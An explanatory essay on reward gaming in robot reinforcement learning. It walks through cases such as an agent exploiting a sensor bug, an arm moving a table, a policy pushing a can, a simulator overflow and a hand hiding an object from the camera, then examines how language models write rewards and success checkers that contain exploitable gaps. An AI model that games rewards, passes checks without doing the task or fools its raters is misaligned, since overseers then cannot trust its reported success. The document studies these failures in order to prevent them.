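The comparison is as clear for some other position and contact rewards, but not for all. A robot that carried butter, an agent that played soccer and an agent that had to keep a door open all satisfied the measure without doing what their designers wanted. The comparison is less clear for an arm that reportedly moved a table instead of the block on it, an arm that forced open its own disabled gripper, and a policy that pushed a can after training on demonstrations of lifting it. In these three cases the object ended up where it was supposed to be, at least by the measure in use, but people can disagree about whether the method was allowed, what the position was relative to, and whether the same thing would happen outside a simulator.

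| Case | Measured quantity | What happened | Intended outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butter robot | Closeness to a plate | The robot stopped just short of the plate | Butter at the plate | Gaming |
| Soccer agent | Contact with the ball | The agent vibrated against the ball | Useful play | Gaming |
| Wall Sensor Stack | Whether a wall sensor is active | The sensor stayed active with nothing touching it | A stack that holds a block against the sensor | Gaming |
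| FetchPush | Distance from block to target | The arm reportedly moved the table | Block at a target on the table | Depends on whether the target belongs to the table or the room |
| Disabled gripper | Where a box ends up | The arm forced its fingers open and gripped the box | Box in many different places, perhaps without gripping | Depends on why the researchers disabled the gripper |
| Can and pot | Whether the can is beside the pot | The policy pushed the can instead of lifting it | Can beside the pot | Not gaming, unless lifting was part of the task |

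### Waiting beside the plate

The pancake developer's butter robot had to travel along a kitchen counter and avoid obstacles. It stopped just short of the plate because its first reward function gave too much reward for being close to it.

The developer's write-up on Unity's site gives the terms of the corrected reward:

- +2 when the butter reaches the plate, which ends the session;
- −2 when the robot falls to the floor, which also ends it;
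- −0.05 for every frame, to encourage speed;
- −0.15 for hitting an obstacle;
- +0.075 *c* for closeness to the plate, where *c* is larger the closer the robot gets.

The developer doesn't give the scale of *c* or the original weight. Suppose that *c* runs from 0 at a distance to 1 beside the plate, and that the robot collects the closeness term at every frame. While it waits, it earns

0.075 *c* − 0.05

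per frame, which is positive whenever *c* is above two thirds. Right beside the plate it would earn 0.025 per frame, so after 80 frames waiting would be worth as much as delivering the butter. On these assumptions, even the corrected reward would favour waiting in a long enough session. The developer reports that the robot now performed quite well, so perhaps *c* stayed lower than this in practice, or the sessions were short, or the robot learned to deliver the butter before it ever discovered waiting.

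Potential-based shaping would be a more reliable fix, and Ng and colleagues give methods for building a potential from distance to a goal. If the closeness term took that form and there were no discounting, a robot that stood still would gain nothing from the term and lose 0.05 per frame.

None of this arithmetic affects the verdict. The reward measured closeness, the developer wanted the butter at the plate, and the robot stopped before delivering it. The verdict would be harder if the robot had waited until the last frame and then driven up to the plate, because it would have collected both rewards and delivered the butter, only late. The penalty for each frame is evidence that the developer cared about speed, but the write-up doesn't specify how late a delivery would be acceptable.

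### Touching the ball

Andre and Teller built a soccer-playing agent that earned a reward for touching the ball. Ng, Harada and Russell recount in their 1999 paper that the agent vibrated against the ball, touching it repeatedly.

The reward was reasonable, because a player who never reaches the ball can't pass or shoot, and in ordinary play frequent contact goes with possession. The vibration suggests that the agent was rewarded for each new touch, since it could have leaned on the ball if it had been rewarded for every moment of contact. If each touch were worth 0.1 and a goal were worth 1, an agent that touched the ball five times a second would earn the value of a goal every two seconds without getting past any opponents.

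"Useful play" is a vaguer outcome than a stack of two bricks, but the vagueness doesn't matter here. Observers who disagree about whether a cautious team that keeps the ball and rarely shoots is playing well would still agree that trembling beside the ball isn't useful play.

Like the butter robot, the agent could collect its bonus repeatedly without making progress. With a potential that was higher during contact, the agent would lose at each separation what it gained at each touch.

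### A sensor that stayed active

The comparison needs a little more care for the Wall Sensor Stack task, because the agent was rewarded for something it really did. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as one of eight tasks in a simulated 3D world. The agent starts in a small room with two blocks and a sensor on the wall. A door stays open only while one of the blocks is touching the sensor. The agent can't hold a block there while walking through the door, so it has to stack the blocks to keep one against the sensor. A large apple in the next room gives the reward and ends the episode.

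The team's agent, R2D3, learned from its own attempts and from 100 demonstrations by three people. All the demonstrators stacked the blocks. R2D3 instead found a bug in the environment. If it pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way, the sensor remained active after the block stopped touching it. The agent could then walk through the door and collect the apple.

R2D3's behaviour is clearly gaming when the comparison is made at the sensor, where the designers had put their requirement. The task description requires a block to be in constant contact with the sensor and says that the agent must stack the blocks. The sensor's state was the proxy for contact, and R2D3 satisfied it with no block touching the sensor and no stack in the room. The behaviour wouldn't be gaming if the intended outcome were only that the agent gets the apple, but the apple was there to give the agent a reason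 to solve the puzzle.

A reader who saw only the published success rates would conclude that the agent had learned to stack. Gulcehre and colleagues count an episode as successful if the agent collects the large apple, and an agent as successful if it does so in at least 75% of its final 25 episodes. An agent that exploits the sensor can pass both tests. The team reports that R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks, including Wall Sensor Stack. The paper does describe the bug in its text.

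The case also shows a limit of demonstrations. Popov and colleagues used states from successful attempts to make a sparse reward learnable, which removed the bonus for flipping the brick. Demonstrations also made the apple reachable for R2D3, and without them the same algorithm never earned a positive reward on any of the eight tasks. The demonstrations led the agent to the blocks and the sensor, but it could still use these objects differently from the demonstrators.

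The verdict would be much less certain if the agent had wedged one block between the sensor and some other part of the room, so that the block stayed in contact without a stack. The sensor would then detect a real contact, and the door would be open for the reason the designers intended. Only the instruction to stack would be unmet. The remaining cases are difficult because they raise the same kind of question, whether an instruction was part of the goal or just the designers' idea of how to reach it.

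### Moving the table instead of the block

According to a report credited to Chopra (2018), a simulated arm in FetchPush moved the table instead of pushing the block. The reward depends on the distance between the block and its target, so we first need to know what the target's position is measured from.

The Farama Foundation's current documentation gives the block's position in global coordinates, which are fixed to the simulated room. To choose a target, the program takes the gripper's starting position and adds a random offset of up to 15 cm in each horizontal direction. It sets the target's height at 0.42 m, the same as the block's height on the table. The program doesn't use the table's position in this calculation or include it in the 25 numbers that describe the gripper and block to the policy.

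Let *T* be the table's position in the room and *b* the block's position on the table. The block's position in the room is then

*w* = *T* + *b*

The dense reward is −|*w* − *g*|, where *g* is the target. Pushing the block changes *b*, and moving the table with the block on it changes *T*. Either can bring *w* to *g*, and the reward is the same.

If the target were a mark painted on the tabletop, the reward would instead depend on the difference between *b* and the mark's position. The next table compares the two versions for a block that starts 20 cm from its target.

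| What the arm does | Final distance, target fixed in the room | Final distance, target marked on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the block 20 cm across the table | 0 | 0 |
| Moves the table 20 cm, carrying the block along | 0 | 20 cm |
| Jerks the table 20 cm the other way, leaving the block behind | 20 cm | 0 |

The reported behaviour, shown in the second row, succeeds if the target is a place in the room and achieves nothing if the target is a place on the table. The third row, which is like pulling a tablecloth from under the dishes, achieves nothing if the target is a place in the room and succeeds if it is a place on the table. Redefining the target relative to the table would therefore remove one loophole and open another, unless the table also stayed still.

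The documentation describes the task as moving the block to "a target position on top of a table". This phrase fits both versions, since the table doesn't move in normal use and the two distances are always equal. The frame of reference matters only when an arm can shift the table. The documentation states that the robot's base stays fixed but doesn't say the same of the table, and its version history, which begins with version 1, lists no change to the table. A movable table would create this ambiguity whether or not the 2018 run happened exactly as reported.

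The right frame of reference depends on what the block is for. If a second, stationary robot is going to pick it up, the block has to be at a particular place in the room. An arm that gets it there by moving the table has then succeeded, as long as nothing else on the table mattered. If the arm is setting out pieces on a board, only the block's position on the board matters. The comparison between proxy and outcome gives a definite answer in either case, but the stated outcome doesn't specify which frame to use.

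The documentation says that the arm should move the block "by pushing with its gripper". If that is a requirement, moving the table fails whichever frame is used. But the phrase may only describe what the designers expected to see, and the current wording may have been written after the report.

### A disabled gripper that gripped a box

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In one experiment it describes, by Ecarlat and colleagues, a robot arm was able to grip even though its gripper was disabled. An evolutionary algorithm makes many variants of a controller, keeps the better ones and varies those again. Ecarlat and colleagues used one called MAP-Elites, which looks for a wide range of behaviours instead of a single best one. They wanted to collect controllers that would move a small box to as many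 different places on a table as possible.

With a working gripper, the arm learned to grasp the box and launch it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close. Some controllers still learned to carry the box to a broad range of positions, far more than one would expect from an arm that could only push it around clumsily. These controllers first pushed the box towards the arm's base, then brought the closed gripper in and swept it quickly across the table. The collision forced the fingers apart, and the box lodged firmly between them.

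The measured quantity was the box's location, and the box really was in the measured locations. The arm therefore satisfied the proxy and also achieved the stated goal of reaching as many places as possible. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* nevertheless describes the result as "undermining the experimenters' intent", because the arm had in effect repaired its gripper.

That description combines what the researchers expected with what they wanted. They may have expected clumsy pushing, but a wrong prediction doesn't make the result a failure. The grip counts as gaming only if it defeats something they wanted. The forced grip is an excellent result if they disabled the gripper to find out what a damaged arm could still do, but it is useless to them if they wanted a collection of ways to move a box without grasping it.

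The researchers deliberately disabled the gripper before they saw the result. This is some evidence for the second reading, because it means they did not invent a rule afterwards to condemn an odd behaviour. But it is weak evidence about exactly what they meant to rule out, which could have been closing the fingers on command or holding the box by any means.

Either rule would be easy to add to the outcome. If *q*ₜ is the gap between the fingers at step *t*, a designer could require

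*q*ₜ < 1 mm at every step

as well as checking where the box ends up. The forced grip breaks this condition the moment the fingers separate. A looser rule could allow the fingers to move but reject any attempt in which both of them touch the box while it is off the table. Both are conditions on the whole attempt, whereas the final position of the box depends only on the end of it. The comparison can handle a constraint of this kind perfectly well once someone has included it, so the difficulty again comes from the stated outcome. An observer who looks only at the final arrangement of the objects will miss it, however, and "outcome" is a word that encourages people to look only there.

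A similar case with another arm shows that the purpose of the task matters. Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1996) were evolving networks to move a simulated arm, OSCAR-6, to a target point in the air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* explains that the change had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it slowly swung its elbow away from the target, then whipped it back so that inertia turned the whole robot, and repeated this until it reached the target.

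Both arms worked around a part that didn't function. In OSCAR-6 the fault was an accident, and nobody had intended the arm to work without that motor, so the whipping motion violated no constraint. The arm reached its target, as the researchers had asked. They weren't looking for this solution, but it also led them to the bug.

The same collection classes a third case as a legitimate solution. Cully and colleagues (2015) used MAP-Elites to build up a stock of walking styles for a six-legged robot, so that the robot could switch to a suitable one after an injury. They sorted the styles by the fraction of time each foot spent on the ground and looked for the fastest in every category. They assumed that the category in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty. The simulated robot filled it by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows. (The measurement ignored the first few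 tenths of a second, when the robot was still turning over.)

Elbow walking was useful to the researchers because they were collecting walking styles for damaged robots, and a robot with six damaged feet could use it. This makes it easy to judge, even though it looks at least as much like a trick as the forced grip. The disabled gripper is harder to judge because the anecdote describes the experiment and the surprise but not what the researchers planned to do with the controllers.

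### Pushing a can instead of lifting it

In a more recent case, the designers welcomed the unexpected method. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Li and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a reward of 1 for each attempt that completed the task and 0 otherwise.

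One task was to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the model pushed the can into place without grasping it. It did the same in tasks of putting one object to the left or right of another. The team named this behaviour "pushcut", for a pushing shortcut, and described it as more efficient than the demonstrated method. Their explanation is that grasping and pushing earn the same reward when the task succeeds, so training does not favour grasping.

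The proxy is the simulator's test of completion, and the intended outcome is a can beside a pot. According to the team, the policy passed the test by putting the can beside the pot, so this isn't gaming. It is similar to a FetchPush policy that rolls its block to the target, since the motion is unexpected but the block still arrives.

Someone could object that the demonstrations were part of the specification. The team trained the model on 1,000 of them for this task, and all 1,000 lifted the can. A person who watched them might conclude that lifting mattered, perhaps because the can was full or the table scratched easily. The names of the other tasks also contain the word "place", which most people wouldn't use for shoving something across a table.

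But in this experiment, Li and colleagues needed the demonstrations for a different purpose, which was to get the model started. Without any, the model never completed the task, so it never earned a reward and reinforcement learning could not improve it. With 100 demonstrations, reinforcement learning raised the success rate in the can task from 9.4% to 51.6%, and with 1,000 it raised the rate from 28.1% to 61.2%.

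Li and colleagues also took steps to help the model depart from the demonstrations. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, they note that manipulation tasks usually have many valid solutions and that imitation tends to leave a model with only a few of them. They made the model's choice of actions more random during training. They also left out a standard penalty for straying far from its starting behaviour, partly because the penalty could limit exploration. They would hardly have done this if they had wanted the can lifted, so their choices suggest that they considered the push a success.

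Another user of the same model could reach a different verdict while agreeing on the facts. A café that wanted an open can of soup moved to the stove would want it lifted, a constraint that Li and colleagues' intended outcome doesn't include. The same push would satisfy the reward without giving the café what it wanted. As with the disabled gripper, the stated outcome has to include the constraint, or a behaviour that the user would reject will pass the comparison.

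R2D3 and this model both abandoned the method that every demonstrator had used, but only R2D3 gamed its reward. It finished with no block touching the sensor, whereas this model finished with the can next to the pot. A departure from the demonstrations is a good reason to watch a recording of the behaviour, but it doesn't by itself show that the policy gamed the reward.

The success rates give limited information about pushing because they measure how often the simulator's test passed, and that test is also the reward. In their discussion of pushcut, Li and colleagues show pictures of the behaviour but don't report how often the policy pushed, how much time pushing saved, or how often the can fell over. If the test accepted a can lying on its side next to the pot, some of the successes would be failures to anyone who wanted the can upright.

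### When the result holds only in the simulator

If the aim is a robot that works in a kitchen, getting a simulated can beside a simulated pot may not be enough. The push also has to work on a real can, which depends on friction.

Suppose the gripper pushes slowly on an upright can of radius *R* at height *h* above the table. To keep the can sliding, it has to overcome friction, which takes a force of *μmg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between can and table and *mg* is the can's weight. That force tends to tip the can over its leading edge with a turning effect of *μmgh*. The weight holds the can down with a turning effect of *mgR*. The can tips when the first exceeds the second, which means when

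*h* > *R*/*μ*

An ordinary drinks can has a radius of about 3.3 cm and is about 12 cm tall. If *μ* is 0.3, the can will slide when the arm pushes it at any height up to 11 cm. If *μ* is 0.6, the limit drops to 5.5 cm, and a push at the middle of the can knocks it over. A policy that learned to push on a slippery simulated table could fail on a rubber mat, while one that lifted the can would be much less affected.

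The simulated tasks deliberately vary some conditions between attempts. Li and colleagues list clutter, lighting, backgrounds, table height and the wording of instructions, but not friction.

The team also tested models on real arms after training them only in simulation. Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate over four tasks from 17.5% to 38.5%, but moving a can to a pot wasn't one of the four, so these tests don't show whether the push transfers. They do show how unevenly simulated success can carry over. In stacking bowls, the trained model succeeded in 75.8% of simulated attempts and 70% of real ones. In placing an empty cup, it succeeded in 94.2% of simulated attempts and 10% of real ones. (The paper's text names a different task, handing over a block, where its table of results has the cup. The simulated figure for that task was 57.8%, still far above 10%.)

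The disabled gripper raises the same question. The forced grip could have worked only if the fingers were able to move when something hit them and something then pressed them against the box. Perhaps the controller kept applying force to hold the gripper shut, which would make it behave like a spring clamp. A simulator can represent a disabled joint as one that holds its position but yields to a hard blow, or as one that can't move at all. On a physical gripper, the gears might resist the blow or break, so a sweep of the arm that produces a useful grasp in one simulator could damage real hardware.

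Some simulated results could not happen on any real machine. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a 1997 experiment in which Feldt tried to evolve a program to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The program adjusted the pressure on two drums attached to a cable, and it scored well if the aircraft stopped with little stress on the hook, the cable and the pilot. Evolution almost immediately found programs with near-perfect scores. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

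The simulator recorded a gentle landing, but that force would have torn a real aircraft apart. This is plainly gaming, because the designer wanted a control program for real aircraft and the simulator was only a stand-in. Anyone with a basic knowledge of physics can tell that the simulated landing doesn't match what would happen in reality.

Sometimes a simulation is the only world that matters to its designers, rather than a stand-in for the real one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes NERO, a video game in which players placed walls around simulated robots to train them to get past obstacles. The robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them climb the vertical walls. Real robots couldn't do this, but the designers fixed the bug because climbing made the walls useless for training, so the behaviour failed within the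 game itself. The same is true of R2D3's sensor, which nobody planned to install on a real wall.

Designers can remove part of this difficulty by specifying which world they mean. Until they do, the stated outcome is at fault, as it is when it omits a frame of reference or a rule about grasping. But rewording the can's outcome as "a real can stands beside a real pot" would not show whether the policy achieved it, because the published tests don't include that task. The comparison also requires measuring the outcome, which for the can would mean trying the push on real tables with different amounts of friction.

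## How are object-state rewards written and checked now?

Current benchmarks count a trial as successful only if the object meets several conditions at once, and some research groups now have language models write both the reward and the success test. The better tests would reject the flipped Lego brick and the thrown pancake. But a success test is also a formula computed from object state, so it can omit a requirement, as the Lego grasping bonus did. An omission is most harmful when the policy is trained on the test.

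### Three conditions for a stack

ManiSkill is a library of simulated manipulation tasks that researchers use as a benchmark. In its StackCube task, an arm has to pick up a red cube, put it on a green one and let go. ManiSkill's *Table-Top 2 Finger Gripper Tasks* lists three conditions for success:

- the red cube is on top of the green one, to within half the size of a cube;
- the red cube is static;
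- the robot is not grasping the red cube.

| Behaviour | In position? | At rest? | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls the red cube over on the table | No | Yes | Yes |
| Throws the red cube across the top of the green one | Yes, briefly | No | Yes |
| Holds the red cube in place on the green one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stacks the red cube and lets go | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the first three behaviours fails exactly one condition, so dropping any condition would let one of them through.

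The position condition compares the positions of the two cubes. If the cubes are 4 cm wide, the red cube's centre has to be about 4 cm above the green one's, and rolling the red cube over on the table doesn't bring it closer to that height. A cube that hangs more than half its width over the green cube's edge falls off, so the tolerance is less generous than it sounds.

The second condition, that the cube be at rest, excludes a cube that is only passing through. Allowing half a cube on each side makes the target zone 4 cm wide, so a cube thrown across it at 0.5 m/s stays inside for 0.08 seconds. A simulator that checks 20 times a second would find the cube there once or twice. The third condition excludes a cube that the arm is still holding in the target zone, which the second would allow because a held cube can be perfectly still.

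The test still doesn't check orientation, which makes no difference for a plain cube but would for a brick with studs on one side. It also doesn't check where the green cube is, so the arm could push it across the table first and still pass. A cube propped against the outside of one finger might pass too, depending on how the simulator detects a grasp.

Other tasks in the collection have looser tests. In PushCube, the cube has to be within 10 cm of the target horizontally and still on the table. PullCube has the same horizontal test but doesn't require the cube to be on the table, so an arm that held the cube above the target would pass. In RollBall, the ball only has to be near the target and doesn't have to stop there. In PokeCube, the arm is supposed to push a cube with a peg, but the success conditions cover only the cube's position and whether the robot is still. An arm that pushed the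 cube with its gripper would pass, which is a fault if using the peg is part of the goal. ManiSkill doesn't report any policy exploiting these gaps.

### How a language model writes a reward

Writing tests and rewards by hand takes a long time when a project needs hundreds of tasks. The main alternative began with Eureka (2023), in which a language model reads the simulator's source code and a task description, writes a reward in Python, and revises it based on the trained policy's results.

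Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ANYTASK*, use this approach in a system that produces training data for robot arms with very little human work. A language model proposes a task, such as picking up some marbles and placing them next to a skillet lid, and then writes the code for it. It begins with the success checker. The prompt for the checker contains

- the task and a numbered list of the objects;
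- the robot's reach and payload, and which way the axes point;
- the functions that the code may call, such as one that detects a grasp;
- a worked example, in which an apple counts as picked up if the robot is grasping it and has raised it by half the robot's reach.

The checker's code then goes into the prompts for the remaining functions, including the reward. The reward can't call the checker, but its prompt includes an instruction to use the success condition as a reference.

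The checker prompt also asks the model to rewrite the task description so that it exactly matches the checker. The new description for the marbles task requires the marbles to be within 15 cm of the lid, with a height difference of less than 10 cm, after the robot has released them. This removes vagueness, but it adjusts the intended outcome to fit the checker, which should instead be judged against that outcome. If the model forgets a condition in the checker and then edits the description to match, comparing the two won't reveal the omission. For example, marbles that are still rolling can satisfy both.

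Gong and colleagues measured how often the generated code runs and raised that rate to 96% with a better prompt, but code that runs can still measure the wrong thing.

The system chooses among rewards by training policies on them and measuring how often each policy succeeds. In a comparison of the new version, VIPR-Eureka, with the original Eureka, every task got three tries with three rounds of revision each. A task counted as solved if any round produced a policy that succeeded in more than 10% of attempts, a low bar. VIPR-Eureka solved 57% of tasks on average and the original solved 37%. The solve rate rose from 0% to 57% in stacking but fell from 50% to 17% in drawer opening. VIPR-Eureka's main change was to start episodes with the gripper already at a promising grasp, much as Popov and colleagues had started some of theirs with the brick in hand.

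### A reward that favours holding on

One of the rewards that Gong and colleagues print is for stacking a softball on a large clamp. Let *x* be the horizontal distance between the centres of the ball and the clamp, and *z* the ball's height above the clamp, both in metres. At each step the reward is the sum of

- 1 − tanh(10 |*x* − 0.05|);
- tanh(5 (*z* − 0.03));
- 10,000 if *x* < 0.05 and *z* > 0.03;
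- 100 if the robot is grasping the ball.

The large bonus has no upper limit on height and doesn't require the robot to let go. The robot earns about 10,001 per step when the ball rests in the middle of the clamp, with *z* at 5 cm, and about 10,101 when it holds the ball 30 cm above the clamp, because the grasp adds 100 points and the extra height adds a little more. The difference is only 1%, but it favours never putting the ball down. Popov and colleagues' reward didn't have this problem, since a grasp added nothing once the bricks were stacked.

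The first term contains a separate mistake. The success condition allows the ball to be up to 5 cm off centre, but the language model used that tolerance as a target. The term is therefore highest when the ball is 5 cm to one side, where it stops qualifying for the bonus. The mistake probably matters little here because the term is worth at most 1 point.

Gong and colleagues don't report what a policy trained on this particular reward did, and a later revision could have changed the formula.

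### Making success worth more than everything else

A large enough reward for finishing can stop an arm from lingering to collect intermediate rewards. Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025) use such a reward in ARCHIE, a system described in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*. The user describes the task in ordinary language, including what counts as success and failure. GPT-4 receives this description, the code for the simulator's basic functions, general advice about rewards and a sample reward for picking up a cube. It writes the shaping terms, the success test and, where the task needs one, a failure test in a single pass, so there are no candidates to choose between.

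The reward at each step is

*r* = (sum of shaping terms) + 10 × *T* × max(*B*, 1) × *Φ*

where *T* is the maximum number of steps in an episode, *B* is the sum of the positive shaping terms at that step, and *Φ* is 1 if the success test passes and 0 otherwise. Passing the test also ends the episode.

In one task, the arm has to grasp a blue cube and lift it 5 cm. The main shaping term gives 3 points at each step for each finger touching the cube, so an arm that held the cube for all 1,000 steps without lifting it would collect about 6,000 points. The bonus for lifting it with both fingers touching is about 60,000, which removes the incentive to hold the cube indefinitely.

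The success test also has a gap, and the formula would give a large bonus to a policy that exploited it. The user's description asks for a grasp with both fingers but defines success as the cube being 5 cm above its starting height. GPT-4's test follows that definition and checks only the height. A cube that leaves the table at about 1 m/s rises 5 cm on its own. If the arm knocked it upwards while staying within 10 cm of it, as the failure test requires, the episode would end in success with a bonus of about 10,000. This is less than a proper lift earns but more than the 6,000 for holding on, so the knock could be another local optimum. Turcato and colleagues don't report any such behaviour.

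The person who wrote the description made that omission, and the model copied it. In another task, the model itself seems to have made the mistake. The arm has to lower a vial into a laboratory centrifuge, and the task counts as solved when the vial is at 8 cm or lower with both fingers still touching it. Losing contact counts as failure. As printed, the code negates the failure test twice, so it gives the bonus for a dropped vial and withholds it for one that the arm has lowered properly. The code that ran may have differed from the printed version.

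ARCHIE's stacking test is also almost the reverse of ManiSkill's. It passes while the gripper is still holding the blue cube, if the cube is within 5 mm of the red one horizontally and no more than 25.5 mm above it. If the arm lets go before the test passes, the attempt fails. The user's description asked for this, but it means the two systems' stacking success rates can't be compared.

Turcato and colleagues trained three agents on each of ten tasks. Agents trained with ARCHIE's rewards reached high success rates on most tasks, while those trained with hand-written, distance-only rewards solved only a few. If the evaluation used the generated tests, a test with its condition reversed would produce an equally high success curve. The team also ran some of the trained policies on a real two-armed robot, where anyone watching can see what happened to the objects.

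### Designing the whole learning problem

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents ARPG, a framework in which language models write the reward and also decide what the policy observes, which actions it can take and when an episode ends. Together these choices make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem.

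ARPG divides the work among several agents, all running on GPT-5.2. They specify, in order, the task's parameters, objective, variables, constraints and full MDP, each building on the earlier agents' decisions. Each agent also rates its confidence in its own work from 0 to 1. If the rating is too low, another agent goes through a checklist and sends the work back with a diagnosis. Another group of agents then turns the finished design into simulator code.

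The next table gives the results for Lift, in which an arm has to grasp and raise an object. Each system had ten runs.

| System | Sound design | Code that runs | Policy that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPG | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, revising from error messages | 0 | 9 | 0 |

With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for ARPG's success rate is about 17% to 69%, and 0 successes in 10 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. The difference is clearer on Reach, where the arm only has to move its gripper to a target. ARPG succeeded there in 9 runs and the best alternative in 3.

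The alternatives mostly produced code that ran, but no policy could learn to lift from it. Two of the faults that Je-Gal and colleagues describe closely resemble the Lego problem. Several designs ended the episode if the object's height fell below a fixed value, such as 0.25 m, and some didn't specify how this value related to the height of the tabletop. If the program measures height from the floor and the table is 0.4 m high, this is a reasonable test for a dropped object. But if it measures from the tabletop, a small cube resting on the table is already below the limit, and every attempt ends immediately.

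The other fault is the opposite of the one in the Lego bonus, which rewarded height without checking for a grip. Many of the new designs gave no reward for height until the code detected a grasp. In one from Claude Code, the lifting term is

[grasped] × tanh(*h* / 0.06)

where the bracket is 1 if the robot is grasping the object and 0 otherwise, and *h* is how far the object has risen, in metres. An object in the gripper earns 0.76 at 6 cm, while an object that fails the grasp test earns nothing at any height. This would have stopped the flip. But Je-Gal and colleagues call the grasp test brittle, and an arm that hasn't yet learned to pass it gets no guidance about lifting. A missing condition lets a policy collect reward for the wrong behaviour, and an overly strict one can prevent it from learning the right one.

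In an audit of 50 attempts at designing a walking task for a humanoid, low confidence triggered 60 reviews by the framework of its own work. These reviews raised the share of checklist items that the designs satisfied from 51% to 75%. The corrections fixed 130 violations, left 74 in place and introduced 30 new ones. Nobody audited the work that the agents had rated highly, so the figures don't show how often a confident agent was wrong.

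### Pushing instead of picking up

Detailed reports from 2025 and 2026 of a policy exploiting an object-state reward seem hard to find. In the clearest one, Gong and colleagues mention that on pick-and-place tasks VIPR-Eureka "hacks the reward system by pushing objects instead of picking them up". They don't say how often this happened. VIPR-Eureka solved 73% of the pick-and-place tasks by the 10% standard, but it may have solved some of them by pushing.

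The exploit works because the checker, according to Gong and colleagues, inspects only the first and last states of an attempt. An object the arm pushed across the table can finish in the same place as one it carried. The sample checker for the marbles requires them to be close to the lid, at a similar height and out of the gripper, and a push satisfies all three conditions.

Gong and colleagues wanted demonstrations of picking objects up, for other policies to imitate. A recording of a push is little use for that, even if the object ends up in the right place, and they mention pushing when explaining why VIPR-Eureka's data was hard to learn from. Li and colleagues, by contrast, welcomed nearly the same behaviour when their policy pushed a can into place.

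The shortage of reports is weak evidence that such exploits are uncommon. Most papers report a success rate, and a policy that passes the success test without doing the task raises that rate. The exploit becomes visible only when someone watches the attempts or uses the results for something else.

### When the checker becomes the reward

Suppose an early policy completes a task in 1 of 1,000 attempts, and in another 4 it passes the checker without completing the task. If the checker is only used to measure this policy, the reported success rate is 0.5% instead of 0.1%, which is a small error. If the checker also supplies the reward, training reinforces the wrong behaviour four times as often as the right one, and the reported success rate could climb towards 100% while the real one stays near zero.

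A checker that plays no part in training is more trustworthy because the policy isn't optimized to pass it. The policy might still exploit a gap in the reward, but the checker will catch this unless it has the same gap. For instance, Popov and colleagues' test for a finished stack would reject a flipped brick that had earned the grasping bonus.

The systems above differ in how separate they keep the reward and the success test. ARCHIE doesn't separate them, since the success test directly controls the largest reward. Nor does VIPR-RL, another agent in Gong and colleagues' system, which trains its grasping skills with the checker as the reward. VIPR-Eureka nominally separates them, but the language model sees the checker's code when it writes the reward. The softball reward's 10,000-point bonus uses the checker's thresholds of 5 cm and 3 cm, so any gap in those conditions is in both the reward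 and the checker. Je-Gal and colleagues judge the final policies by task-specific criteria separate from the generated rewards, which makes their 4 out of 10 on Lift more informative than a higher score on a test the policy had trained on.

A separate checker also becomes less reliable when designers use it to choose among policies. If a designer trains nine policies and keeps the one with the highest success rate, a policy has an advantage if the checker counts some of its failures as successes. The effect is milder than training on the checker, because the designer only chooses among finished policies and doesn't adjust each one attempt by attempt.

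Using the checker as the reward still works well if the test covers what the designer cares about, and it removes the shaping terms, which caused the trouble in the Lego case. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a drawer-opening policy on the simulator's own completion signal, which raised the success rate without making the arm open the wrong drawer more often. Training on a learned visual reward did increase wrong-drawer openings. Potential-based shaping can make a checker reward easier to learn from without changing how it ranks policies, so any mistake in that ranking remains.

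A designer who trains on the checker needs a second test for evaluation, and the second test has to measure something that the first one leaves out. Another checker based on the final positions of the objects would approve the pushes again. For a pick-and-place task, the program could record the height of the object's lowest point at every step and require

max over all steps of (height above the table) > 2 cm

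A pushed object stays on the table throughout, so it fails this test. As with the Lego brick, height alone doesn't show that the robot gripped the object, so the program would also need to record the grip.

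## What changes when the reward reads camera images instead of object state?

When a reward is computed from camera images, a robot can earn it by making the scene look right without completing the task, or by doing the right thing to the wrong object. The designer can still compare the reward with the actual outcome, but the reward no longer includes the object-state measurements that showed what happened in the Lego and pancake cases. The designer has to get those measurements another way or judge the outcome from the same images that produced the misleading reward.

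OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example in which people watched pairs of short video clips of a robot and chose the better one. A program fitted a reward function to their choices, and the robot trained on that reward. One robot meant to grasp objects learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. Dharna and colleagues add that the raters had only a single viewpoint.

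One viewpoint is not enough to confirm a grasp because a camera records direction but not distance. A simple camera shows a point at a position proportional to *X*/*Z*, where *X* is the point's distance to the side of the camera's axis and *Z* is its distance in front of the camera. An object 10 cm to the side and 80 cm away therefore appears at the same spot as a hand 5 cm to the same side and 40 cm away, although they are about 40 cm apart. The two positions, or a contact reading of zero, would show that the hand was empty. A rater who sees only the image could mistake this for a grasp, and a second rater watching the same clip would probably make the same mistake. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

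### Rewards from video

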